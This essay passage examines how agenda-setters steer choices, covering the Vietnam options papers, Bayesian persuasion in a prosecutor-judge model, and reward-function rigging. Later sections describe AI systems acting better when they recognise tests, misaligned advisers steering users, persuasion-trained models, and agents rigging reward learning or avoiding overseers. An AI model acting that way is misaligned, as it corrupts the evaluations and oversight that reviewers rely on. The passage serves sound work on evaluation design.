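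A weaker version of the defence, that no agenda is neutral, has the same weakness as the argument that all framing is permissible because some framing is unavoidable. Somebody had to choose an order for the club, and any way of dividing up a few hundred fleets would have helped some of them and hurt others, but that person didn't have to choose the order to get particular planes. Some agendas are also more neutral than others. When there is a Condorcet winner and people vote sincerely, one-to-one votes between whole fleets lead to it in any order.

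Levine and Plott did not defend people who use a position of trust to steer a group through its agenda without disclosing that they are doing so. This is a large exception, because people who write agendas usually hold such a position. Members let a secretary or a committee draw up the questions because they assume the questions are meant to find out what the members want. If the flying club assumed this about Levine and Plott, and the two did not disclose their plan, the exception covers their own case.

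The exception is also hard to reconcile with the claim that there is nothing to subvert. If the club had no preference of its own, disclosure would give its members nothing to protect. It makes more sense to say that members have a claim to a procedure they would accept if they knew its purpose, whether or not there is a Condorcet winner. On this view, the colour-choosing group also has a complaint, because its members could have drawn lots for the order even though they couldn't all have had their favourite colour.

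Levine and Plott could easily have disclosed which fleet they wanted and asked somebody with different preferences to check the questions. Members could then have objected to an order that favoured that fleet. But they would not have learned from a warning about bias which fleet they were missing, and few would have wanted to trace every path through the agenda.

A final challenge round would have helped more. After the last item, any member could have proposed a complete fleet to run against the one the agenda had produced. According to the reconstructed preferences, the Condorcet winner would have won if anybody had proposed it, and no later challenger could have beaten it. All members would need the right to propose, since Ali and colleagues show how much one person can do with a monopoly on proposals. In a cycle, the challenges could go on forever, so the club would also need to limit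 their number and draw lots to decide who goes last.

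## The Vietnam options papers and meetings of 1964 and 1965

Members of the flying club knew there were fleets they never got to vote on. A president who receives a paper with three options is in a weaker position, because perhaps only its drafters know what they left out. The option set, meaning the alternatives put before the chooser, can then steer the decision without any vote.

President Lyndon Johnson received such a paper on Vietnam in late 1964. On 1 November the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, shelled an American airbase at Bien Hoa and killed four Americans. Johnson did not retaliate, but his administration set up a working group to study what to do next. William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, chaired it, and its members came from the State Department, the Defense Department, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed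 services. The group reported to senior officials called the Principals, who made a recommendation to Johnson.

The fullest account of its work is the Pentagon Papers' *Military Pressures Against NVN* (2011), part of a history of the war that the Defense Department compiled in secret.

### Three options and a favourite

William Bundy drafted the summary of the options with John McNaughton of the Defense Department, according to the source notes in the State Department's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7*. On 19 November Bundy described the options to Johnson:

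- **Option A:** continue as at present, and add reprisals for any further attacks like the one on Bien Hoa.
- **Option B:** attack North Vietnam hard and fast, without making negotiations the immediate goal.
- **Option C:** attack the North slowly and under tight control, in order to bring about negotiations.

Johnson's advisers told him which option the staff preferred. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House* (1964) records that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser and William's brother, said the planners were increasingly focusing on C. He added that they would continue to do so unless Johnson indicated otherwise. (A chronology in the Pentagon Papers gives B as the group's favourite, but this is probably a slip, since the analysis in the same volume says the group preferred C.)

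In the group's written evaluation, option A offered little hope of an independent South Vietnam. Option B had the best chance of achieving American aims, but also a considerably higher risk of a major war with North Vietnam and possibly China. Option C was less risky than B and more promising than A, but the group acknowledged that even at best, North Vietnam might only pretend to comply and then try to subvert the South later.

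The drafters may have made B look worse on purpose. An early version allowed time to assess the results of each step and assumed that talks would start at some point. Later versions had a faster, less flexible pace and a longer refusal to negotiate. The Pentagon Papers suggest that one motive may have been to "make this option unattractive to higher authority". The historians infer this from the documents, and they also offer the more innocent explanation that C had become tougher, so B may have needed to change to remain distinct from it.

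The Joint Chiefs' reaction gives the suspicion some support. Members who favoured C had treated B as the military's option, but the Joint Chiefs disowned it, saying it was not a valid statement of any authoritative view they knew of. They proposed their own intense campaign, which they could suspend early if it achieved its objectives.

By the end of November, the three options had become much more alike. Option A now included some low-level pressure on the North, and C resembled the original B. Robert Johnson, a State Department member of the group, complained that the tougher C was hardly different from B. All three involved military pressure on the North and set unrealistic conditions for talks. The president would get more pressure whichever option he picked, much as a spectator in the equivoque gets the same card whichever ones they touch, although the president, unlike the spectator,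 could have sent the paper back.

### How withdrawal dropped out

The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes an earlier, broader list in an October 1964 paper, which had five options, three of them involving negotiation. One was to continue the existing programmes but "wink at" talks among the Vietnamese themselves. The working group took up this material on 7 November, but its own task list called for three options.

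An option seems to have disappeared during the meeting on 19 November. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told Johnson that the planners had focused on three alternatives, the first being a negotiated settlement on any basis obtainable. When Johnson asked for a restatement, William Bundy gave him options A, B and C, in which "continue as at present" had replaced the negotiated settlement. The memorandum does not record anyone remarking on the change.

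McGeorge Bundy pointed out that work had not advanced on the "devil's advocate" exercise, which was supposed to make a persuasive case for negotiation and withdrawal. Rusk and William Bundy replied that George Ball, the under secretary of state, had made some progress, but somebody noted that Ball had been busy with other assignments. Rusk assured Johnson that they would not let irresistible momentum build up behind any one option. Johnson then asked for the military to take part in the decision, but the memorandum doesn't show him asking for Ball's paper.

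Ball was absent when the Principals met on 28 November to settle their recommendation, according to the CIA's *Meeting on Southeast Asia, 1100 hours, 28 November* (1964).

The group had also dismissed withdrawal when it discussed American aims. In an early draft, it asked how much risk and loss the United States should accept to hold South Vietnam. The draft included a fallback position, under which the United States would hold on for as long as possible and, if the South fell, persuade other Asian countries that the causes were local. Vice Admiral Lloyd Mustin, who represented the Joint Chiefs, replied that there was no alternative to holding the country. The final paper kept the fallback aims word for word and changed only their framing, as in the disease problem. It now introduced them solely as something whose drawbacks needed weighing.

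The Joint Chiefs pointed out most plainly that an option was missing from the working group's paper, even though they didn't want it. They sent the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, a list of five alternatives, the first of which was to end American commitments and withdraw as gracefully as possible. They noted that the paper implied this course without identifying it as a separate option.

Ford (1964), the CIA's representative, objected from the other direction in *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers*. He agreed that the United States needed a new course and called the papers careful and sophisticated. But he thought option C would probably bog down in an ambiguous result, and he wanted the group to examine a stronger version of option A more seriously. He addressed these doubts to the head of the CIA, not to Johnson.

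The Principals eventually combined an extended Option A with the first steps of Option C, as Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador in Saigon, had proposed. On 1 December Johnson approved a first phase of slightly increased pressure and accepted in principle a second phase of gradually escalating air strikes on the North.

The Pentagon Papers conclude that the officials' compromises prevented "any real Presidential choice among viable options". That describes the options paper fairly, but it doesn't show that the staff deceived Johnson. He knew that they were leaning towards Option C and that nobody had finished the case for withdrawal. The historians also think the White House was probably giving the group some guidance. If so, the staff may have left out withdrawal because they believed Johnson didn't want to see it.

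### Why a middle option attracts

Henry Kissinger, who became national security adviser in 1969, describes this kind of list in *White House Years* (1979) as a standard bureaucratic device. It leaves the decision-maker only one real option and puts it in the middle. His joke example was a choice between nuclear war, present policy and surrender.

That trick would work on a perfectly rational chooser, because two of the options are unacceptable. Experiments suggest that a middle option can also gain support when the others are acceptable, which is called the compromise effect. Itamar Simonson proposed it in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989). Simonson and Tversky gave a well-known example in *Choice in Context* (1992), in which people chose between cameras of increasing price and quality:

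| Camera | Share with two on offer | Share with three on offer |
|---|---|---|
| $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| $469.99 | Not offered | 21% |

The middle camera gained share when the expensive one was added, even though the new option gave people a reason to abandon it. Among those who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the share taking the $239.99 model rose from 50% to 72% (57 ÷ 79). Simonson argues that people who are unsure how to trade price against quality choose a compromise because it is easy to defend. He found that the effect tended to be stronger when people expected to justify their choice to others, as presidents do.

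The attraction effect works by adding an option that makes another one look good. Huber, Payne and Puto introduced it in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). The added option, or decoy, is worse than the target in every respect, but not worse than the target's rival in every respect. Almost nobody should choose the decoy, and it shouldn't help the target either. In most standard theories of choice, adding an option *z* can't make people more likely to choose *x*:

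*P*(*x* from {*x*, *y*}) ≥ *P*(*x* from {*x*, *y*, *z*})

Decoys can break this rule. When Simonson and Tversky offered people $6 or an elegant pen, 36% took the pen. When they also offered a less attractive pen, 2% chose it and the share taking the elegant pen rose to 46%.

The attraction effect has not held up well outside such tidy problems. Frederick, Lee and Baskin, in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), found it when they described options with numbers, but it mostly vanished when people could see or taste some of what they were choosing. Yang and Lynn (2014) found a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only if people notice that it is inferior and don't already have strong preferences. This defence is reasonable, but it means that a decoy would matter in fewer real decisions.

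The compromise effect fits the Vietnam paper better than the attraction effect, which doesn't apply because neither A nor B was worse than C in every respect. A carried less risk than C, and B promised more. Policy papers often rate options briefly on a few criteria, much as these experiments do. But the officials had weeks to think and strong views of their own, and their final recommendation lay between A and C. Their shared refusal to consider giving up South Vietnam explains more of the outcome than the layout of the list does.

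The layout may still have made the omission of withdrawal matter more. "Continue as at present" was the mildest option on the list. If withdrawal had been included, that option would have fallen between withdrawal and two bombing campaigns, and a cautious president could have defended it as a compromise.

Officials seem to have understood the appeal of a middle option. In the summer of 1965, Johnson received rival papers in which William Bundy proposed a "Middle Way" and Ball offered "A Compromise Solution", according to University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*.

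### The debate of July 1965

By July 1965 American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, and the question was how many troops to send to the South, where the United States already had about 75,000. McNamara recommended raising this to about 175,000 in 1965, with perhaps 100,000 more in early 1966, according to Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara’s Memo to President Johnson*. Johnson's advisers met to discuss the plan on 21 July.

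The State Department's *Notes of Meeting* preserves the handwritten notes of Johnson's aide Jack Valenti. Before Johnson came in, his advisers talked as if the matter were settled. McNamara wanted a statement to the American people within a week. Rusk wanted civilians to testify in Congress, to dispel the feeling that the military was making the decisions. Bundy suggested that Rusk follow the president's speech with a statement of "total unanimity".

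Johnson arrived at 11:30 and asked what the alternatives were. He asked whether anyone opposed McNamara's plan, and Ball said that he foresaw a perilous voyage but would be committed to a decision to go ahead. When Johnson asked whether they could make a case for getting out, Ball said he had already had his "day in court". Johnson invited him to present the case that afternoon anyway.

Ball then argued that the United States couldn't win. He predicted a long war in which rising casualties would increase the pressure to strike at the North, and he thought failing against guerrillas would be worse than leaving. His plan for withdrawal was itself an engineered choice, in which the United States would make proposals that the South Vietnamese government couldn't accept, so that it would ask the Americans to go.

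Johnson asked whether other countries would call the United States a paper tiger for breaking the word of three presidents. McGeorge Bundy, Rusk and Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, argued against Ball.

In *Planning a Tragedy* (1982), the political scientist Larry Berman argues that Johnson had already decided and used the debate to legitimize his decision. His most important evidence is a cable that Cyrus Vance, McNamara's deputy, sent McNamara on 17 July, four days before the meeting. It said that the president currently intended to go ahead with the plan for 34 battalions, which was the core of the increase. Valenti's notes of what the advisers said before Johnson arrived are consistent with this argument. William Bundy recalled that Johnson met privately with McNamara and Rusk between the two sessions, but no other record of that conversation has turned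 up.

Other scholars argue that Johnson was still listening. In *The Mythology Surrounding Lyndon Johnson, His Advisers, and the 1965 Decision to Escalate the Vietnam War* (1988), David Barrett points to the range of people whose advice Johnson sought, including opponents of escalation. The notes also show Johnson asking hard questions, such as why North Vietnam wouldn't match 100,000 more Americans with 100,000 more of its own men. In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, Johnson later wrote that they had discussed Ball's approach at length but that Ball had not produced a convincing case or a viable alternative, though Johnson had an obvious interest in remembering it that way.

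None of these documents settles the dispute, because a "current intention" can change and a president who has made up his mind can still ask good questions for the record. More notes have become available since Berman's book, including the LBJ Presidential Library's *July 21-27, 1965 Meetings on Vietnam* (1965), a 46-page folder that the library added to its files in 1985.

Part of the plan still seems to have been open. McNamara had recommended calling up 235,000 reservists, but a week later Johnson announced more troops without calling up the reserves. The discussions between 21 and 28 July may therefore have affected how the country went to war, but there is little sign that Ball had a real chance of stopping it. Johnson told him on the first morning that he saw "very little alternative" to what they were doing. Johnson seems to have nearly made up his mind about the troops but to have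 been more open about the reserves. Courts that review public consultations have to draw a similar distinction between a leaning and a closed mind.

### Deceived by staff, or staging for others

In November 1964 the working group prepared the options and Johnson was to choose among them. If Berman is right about July 1965, Johnson had already chosen and was himself preparing what Congress, the public and his own officials would later learn about how he had decided. Congress was entitled to more than an account of the decision, because the Constitution gives it the power to declare war. Yet the Pentagon Papers note that in the debates of 1964 nobody seriously raised the question of constitutional authority for open acts of war against a sovereign nation.

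When staff hide an option from a president, they take away part of his authority, which he can recover by asking for the missing paper, as Johnson could have done on 19 November. When a president stages a debate, he keeps his authority but misleads the people who accept his decision because they think he weighed the alternatives. Those people have no missing paper to ask for, because Ball's objections are in the notes, where they make the decision look more carefully considered.

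A finished case for withdrawal in the 1964 options paper could therefore have helped Johnson choose, because it would have widened his options. When Ball presented such a case in July 1965, Johnson may already have told the Pentagon what he intended, and Ball had promised that morning to support the decision if it went against him, so his dissent could have helped Johnson persuade others.

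## A prosecutor who decides what a judge will see

Johnson's staff steered him partly by leaving withdrawal off the list of options. A preparer can also steer a chooser who sees every option, receives no false information and knows what the preparer wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how, using a model of a courtroom. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

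### The best investigation

A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. (At exactly 50% she has no preference, but by assumption she convicts.) Before the investigation, she and the prosecutor both think guilt is 30% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

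The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. The judge knows the design, and the prosecutor must report the result truthfully. She always acquits if he investigates nothing, and she convicts 30% of the time if he orders a test that always reveals the truth.

He can do better with a test that makes mistakes in only one direction. Every guilty defendant tests "guilty", and so do 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

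1. All 30 guilty defendants test "guilty".
2. Of the 70 innocent defendants, 30 test "guilty" (70 × 3/7) and 40 test "innocent".
3. Half of the 60 people who test "guilty" really are guilty, so the judge puts their guilt at 50% and convicts them.
4. The 40 people who test "innocent" are all innocent, and she acquits them.

Bayes's rule gives the same answer for the third step:

*P*(guilty | tests "guilty") = (0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

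The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

No other test would get the prosecutor more convictions. The judge convicts only if at least half of the people with a given result are guilty, so with 30 guilty people she can convict at most 60. In general, if the prior probability of guilt is *p* and the judge convicts at a higher threshold *t*, the prosecutor can get a conviction rate as high as *p* ÷ *t*.

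The test is useless to the judge. She gets 70 cases right (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if she had acquitted everybody without hearing evidence.

The judge's beliefs after the test must average to her belief before it, as they do here (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%). Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit Bayes's rule puts on the prosecutor, who can otherwise choose any distribution of her beliefs. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, traces the method to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's work in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They were studying whether American negotiating tactics might reveal information about the American arsenal.

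### Knowing the threshold

The prosecutor gets so many convictions because he knows exactly how sure the judge needs to be, and gives her no more certainty than that. If she needs to be surer, he has to order a more accurate test:

| Judge convicts at | Innocent people who test "guilty" | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3/7 | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 1/21 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
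| 100% | None | 30 | None |

The judge can reach the bottom row even if she would be willing to convict at 50%. She announces that she will acquit unless the investigation leaves no doubt, and the prosecutor's best response is then to order a test that reveals everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention this possibility in a footnote. The announcement works only if it binds her. If a test left her 80% sure of guilt, she would be tempted to convict, and a prosecutor who expected her to give in would go back to choosing a test that leaves her only 50% sure. A rule that she can't waive would be more believable than a personal resolution.

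*Information Bargaining* (2025) develops the idea that the judge can make commitments too, and argues that the prosecutor's advantage comes partly from making the first proposal, not only from having private information. The evidence comes from language models playing these games in 87 settings. Only two of the five models tested gave answers close enough to established theory to be used, so the results are weak evidence of how human judges would bargain.

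Keeping the threshold secret also helps. Suppose the prosecutor thinks the judge is equally likely to require 50% or 90%. A test designed for 50% would not persuade a judge who requires 90%, so he could expect convictions in only 30% of cases. A test designed for 90% would work at either threshold and get him convictions in 33%. He should choose the more accurate test, and a judge who would have settled for 50% then decides about 97 cases in 100 correctly instead of 70. He would choose the weaker test only if he thought the probability of the lower threshold was above 5/9. Secrecy has a drawback, though, because people have a fair claim to know what standard they must meet.

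The prosecutor's advantage disappears if there is no threshold. Suppose the judge sets a sentence in proportion to her belief, with three years for a 30% chance of guilt and ten years for certainty. Her beliefs average 30% under every test, so the average sentence is three years whatever the prosecutor does. Courts can't decently punish people this way, but somebody who reviews a product could allow a small trial when the evidence is middling and a wider release when it is strong.

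### Whether this is manipulation

Kamenica and Gentzkow write that the judge understands the prosecutor's "intent of manipulating her action", but they don't argue that the prosecutor's conduct is manipulation in the philosophers' sense. On Klenk's account it probably is. The prosecutor chose the 3/7 error rate for its effect on the verdict, and he would raise it if the judge lowered her threshold. He doesn't care whether the test helps her see what she has reason to do.

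Most of the other accounts suggest that the prosecutor isn't manipulating the judge. The judge knows how the investigation was designed, so the influence isn't hidden. She also doesn't make the kind of mistake Noggle's account requires, since people who test "guilty" do have a 50% chance of being guilty. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2025) describes a case closer to the prosecutor's, in which someone argues honestly for a conclusion but leaves out a fact that might lead the listener astray. This counts as "rational manipulation" only if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission, and the judge does have one. She can also ignore the investigation, so it can't leave her worse off by her own standards than having no evidence.

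I think the second side is right about the judge in the model, whose reasoning nobody bypasses or impairs, but only because she knows the test's error rate. A judge who assumed that the prosecutor had picked the most accurate test available might treat a "guilty" result as near-proof. The prosecutor would then be exploiting a false belief, even though he had reported every result truthfully.

The 30 innocent people the judge convicts have a complaint even if she is fully informed. In the model, the prosecutor could just as easily use an accurate test, but he avoids it because it would clear them. Mitchell argues in a paper on wrongful rational persuasion that persuasion can be wrong even when it respects the listener's reasoning. Here it mostly wrongs third parties, and the judge's consent to the procedure doesn't settle whether they have reason to accept it.

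### A developer who chooses the safety tests

The same arithmetic applies to AI safety reviews. Suppose an outside reviewer thinks that 30% of new models are safe enough to release, and approves a model if she is at least 50% confident that it is safe. The developer picks tests that every safe model passes and that 3/7 of unsafe models also pass, perhaps by leaving out the hardest attacks. It reports all the results. The reviewer approves 60 models out of 100, and half of those are unsafe. If she required 90% confidence, she would approve about 33, including about three unsafe ones.

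The developer wouldn't need to know this theory. If it remembered which test reports had won approval, it could commission only similar ones.

Unlike the prosecutor, real developers may also be able to hide results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, let a few preferred companies test several versions privately and submit only the score of the one they liked best. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Readers could have discounted a score if they knew it was the best of ten, but the policy was undisclosed.

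Disclosure would help, but the courtroom model suggests that it isn't enough. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies disclose how difficult their test questions are and whether a model might have seen them in training. It says this would make strategic test design "legible and contestable", though it would not end it. The prosecutor's design is already fully legible to the judge, who still convicts 60% of defendants. Most of the benefit would have to come from letting someone contest the choice of tests, for example by adding one.

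Preregistration has a similar limit. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that developers publicly register in advance what evidence would signal a substantial increase in risk. This would make it harder to explain away a bad result later. But a developer could register weak tests and report them faithfully, and would then, like the prosecutor, still have chosen what evidence others see.

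### Language models as the prosecutor

An AI system can also choose what somebody sees. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had language models argue for claims taken from debate websites and similar sources, and measured how far a listener moved towards the claim. Stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, moved the listener further. A small model became comparable to much larger ones after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for successful persuasion.

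The listener in these experiments was a small language model. In a check, 45 people mostly found its changes of mind reasonable, but nobody measured whether the arguments would have changed their own minds. The models making the arguments were choosing what to say about a contested claim, which is a less constrained task than designing a test with a known error rate.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much a person can learn from an AI adviser with the wrong goal. The person answers a list of yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible. The AI knows all the answers but wants her to say "yes" as often as possible. If it pursues that goal optimally, its advice eliminates at most half of the mistakes she would expect to make without it. If the questions are statistically independent, it eliminates none. The judge, who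 has one question to answer and gains nothing from the test, is the simplest example.

When the answers are correlated, the AI can't always mislead her about one question without revealing something about another. In one example with six questions, she gets about 26% more right answers than she would on her own. These results are theorems about an idealized adviser, so they don't show how often real systems behave this way.

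### When the prosecutor has less control

The model assumes that the judge can trust the report. American law partly supports this assumption. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will volunteer the unfavourable evidence anyway.

The prosecutor doesn't need the judge's complete trust. Suppose she knows there is some chance that he will replace the test result with "guilty". As long as this chance is no more than 3/7, he can still get 60% convictions by ordering a more accurate test to compensate. If it is any higher, a report of "guilty" can't make her 50% sure of guilt, so she convicts nobody. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies this kind of partial trust, using a central bank whose report may have been dictated by a political leader.

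The prosecutor also has to know the judge's starting belief. If she thinks guilt is 29% likely and he designs his test for 30%, a "guilty" result raises her belief to only 48.8% and she acquits everybody. A sensible prosecutor would leave a margin for error, which makes the test a little more accurate. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) examines an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's starting belief. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, studies a prosecutor and judge who start from different beliefs. Kamenica reports that the prosecutor can usually still gain from designing the test, so disagreement alone doesn't protect the judge.

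A defence lawyer who can order tests changes the outcome much more. She can order a further test of the 60 people who tested "guilty", which clears some of the innocent ones. As long as the judge is uncertain, one side gains from more testing, the defence if the judge would convict and the prosecutor if she would acquit. Testing therefore continues until the judge knows the truth and convicts only the 30 guilty people. This follows from a general result in Kamenica's review.

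The lawyers' opposed interests matter more than their number. Two prosecutors who both wanted convictions could leave the judge convicting 60% of defendants. Each side must also be able to run any test the other can, which an outside critic without access to an AI model cannot do. Yachbes and Tardos describe a 2025 result by Collina and colleagues that several competing, misaligned AI advisers can serve a person almost as well as one perfectly aligned adviser. The result holds only if some weighted mixture of the advisers' goals comes close to the person's own, so several advisers with the same bias would not help.

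The simplest remedy is for the judge to commission the most accurate test available herself, so that the prosecutor has no test to design. This is harder for someone reviewing an AI system, because she needs the developer's cooperation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists what the developer and the outside evaluators would need to agree on beforehand, including what the evaluators may examine, when and for how long. A developer that negotiates these terms keeps some of the prosecutor's power to decide what the reviewer sees.

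The AI system may also behave better when it recognizes a test, which lowers its measured failure rate. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives the measured rate as *p*(1 − *dε*), where *p* is the true failure rate, *d* is the share of test cases the system recognizes, and *ε* is the share by which it cuts its failures in those cases. A system that fails 10% of the time, recognizes 80% of the tests and halves its failures on them would have a measured failure rate of 6%.

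The proposed solution draws the test cases at random from the system's ordinary work. The auditor seals the list before the work starts and opens it afterwards, so neither the system nor the developer can tell which cases will count, and the auditor can't change the selection after seeing the results. This works only if the system is already in use, so a reviewer deciding whether to allow a first release would need to start with a limited trial.

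## Choosing who is asked: a learning machine and the auditors of Gujarat

The prosecutor needed a carefully designed test because he couldn't choose his judge. If he could, he would only need to know which judges convict easily, and he would get the verdict he wanted even if every judge were honest and open-minded. A preparer can likewise get the decision they want, without changing anyone's mind, by picking the expert the chooser will believe.

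*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how a machine could steer the choice of its own goals. Developers often train an AI system, or agent, with a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does. A good rule is hard to write by hand, so some agents learn theirs from people. An agent that finishes learning before it starts to act gains nothing by influencing what people teach it, but one that learns while it acts can raise its score by getting people to give it an easier rule.

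### The convenient parent

In the paper's main example, a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and treats the answer as final. The child is the agent, and the parent's answer fixes its reward function. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the child gets 10 points if the answer is "banker" and 1 point if it is "doctor".

A child who would rather be a banker than a doctor has to ask one parent which career to pursue. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it will ask the mother. Both parents have honest opinions and nobody has pressured either of them, but the child has chosen its own career by choosing whom to ask.

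Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift the reward function it should expect to end up with. To make this precise, let *h* be the history of everything the agent does and observes, and let *π* be its policy, or plan for choosing actions. *P*(*R* | *h*) is the probability that the learning process gives to the reward function *R* after that history. The average reward function under a policy is then

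*E*(*R* | *π*) = Σ *P*(*h* | *π*) × *P*(*R* | *h*) × *R*

where the sum runs over all histories and reward functions. The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, at every stage of the process. With two careers, this means that the chance of hearing "banker" must be the same whichever parent the child asks.

A stronger property is being uninfluenceable. Here the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not alter. Each possible world *μ* has its own probabilities for the reward functions, and the agent just averages over the worlds it might be in:

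*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *μ*) × *P*(*μ* | *h*)

What the child believes about the parents determines which kind of process it has:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on either career | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
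| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the second case, the parents may disagree. If they do, no fact settles which career is right until the child asks one of them. The child's choice of parent then determines the right career, although the child can't tell in advance which career that will be.

An agent may still be able to exploit such a process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess. A coin flip decides which side it plays, and it gets a point if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the goals and get the point if its side *loses*. The chance that a white victory earns the point is 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent should make the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

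Riggable processes are worse, because the agent will even give up points to get the answer it wants. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child a point in either career. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 points is better than the 1 point it would get by asking the father. Yet asking the father would have earned 10 points instead of 9 by the banker's standard, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's. Asking the mother is worse by both standards, but because the choice of parent also determines which standard applies, the child would ask her at any penalty below 9 points.

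The agent may also avoid asking anyone. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a twelve-square grid, with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope in different places. When both parents would have answered "doctor", the agent asked neither. It remained half committed to banking, took the money and expected 4.9 points. It earned −0.1 when scored by the answer it had avoided learning. A company that expects every competent auditor to object has a similar reason not to hire one.

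### Fixing the question in advance

Armstrong and colleagues remove the incentive by defining the right answer so that the agent can't affect it. They illustrate this with an envelope. If the agent must maximize the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change the contents. If it must maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own reward. But if it must maximize what the envelope *would* have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, writing in the envelope is pointless, because doing so gives it no information about the answer it needs.

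For the child, they define the right career as whatever the mother would say if the child went straight to her. The father's answer is then only a clue to hers, so the child gains nothing by choosing the parent more likely to give the answer it wants. On the grid, an agent with this definition that already knew the mother would say "banker" went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The riggable agent also knew this but went to ask her first, and scored 9.5.

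This solution takes the choice away from the agent, but somebody still has to choose the mother as the parent to ask. A designer who wanted the child to become a banker could have chosen her for that reason. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so the designers have to get a great deal right in advance.

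Even an uninfluenceable process wouldn't have protected the judge. Guilt is a fact about the world that the prosecutor can't change, and her belief in it averages 30% whatever he investigates, just as the average reward function stays the same in an unriggable process. He still raises the conviction rate from 0 to 60%, because the outcome of a yes-or-no decision can change even when the average belief behind it doesn't.

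An agent with an uninfluenceable process wants to find the right answer, so it has no reason to choose a misleading test, whereas the prosecutor doesn't care about the right answer. Someone who reviews AI models therefore has to worry about both who chooses the tests and who chooses the tester.

A made-up example shows what can go wrong when developers choose their own auditors. Suppose that 30 out of 100 models are safe and that a reviewer approves a model if she is at least 50% sure it is safe. Three-quarters of auditors are strict and pass only the safe models, while the rest are lenient and pass everything. If the reviewer assigns auditors at random, the 30 safe models pass along with 17 or 18 unsafe ones, so she can be 63% sure that a model that passes is safe. If the developers choose, they all pick lenient auditors and all 100 models pass. A reviewer who still assumes the auditors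 were assigned at random approves every model, including the 70 unsafe ones. If she knows how they were chosen, she learns nothing from the audits, remains only 30% sure that any model is safe, and refuses them all.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Something like this happened in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court-ordered scheme has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who sent the report to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what would happen if plants could no longer choose their auditors.

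The scheme already had safeguards against conflicts of interest. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. The reports were still unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its reviews were mostly a formality.

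The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. Duflo and colleagues picked about half of the plants at random for a new arrangement with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
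- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, they also sent back-checkers to some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. These auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, an important air pollutant. The back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported a suspiciously large number of readings just below the limit.

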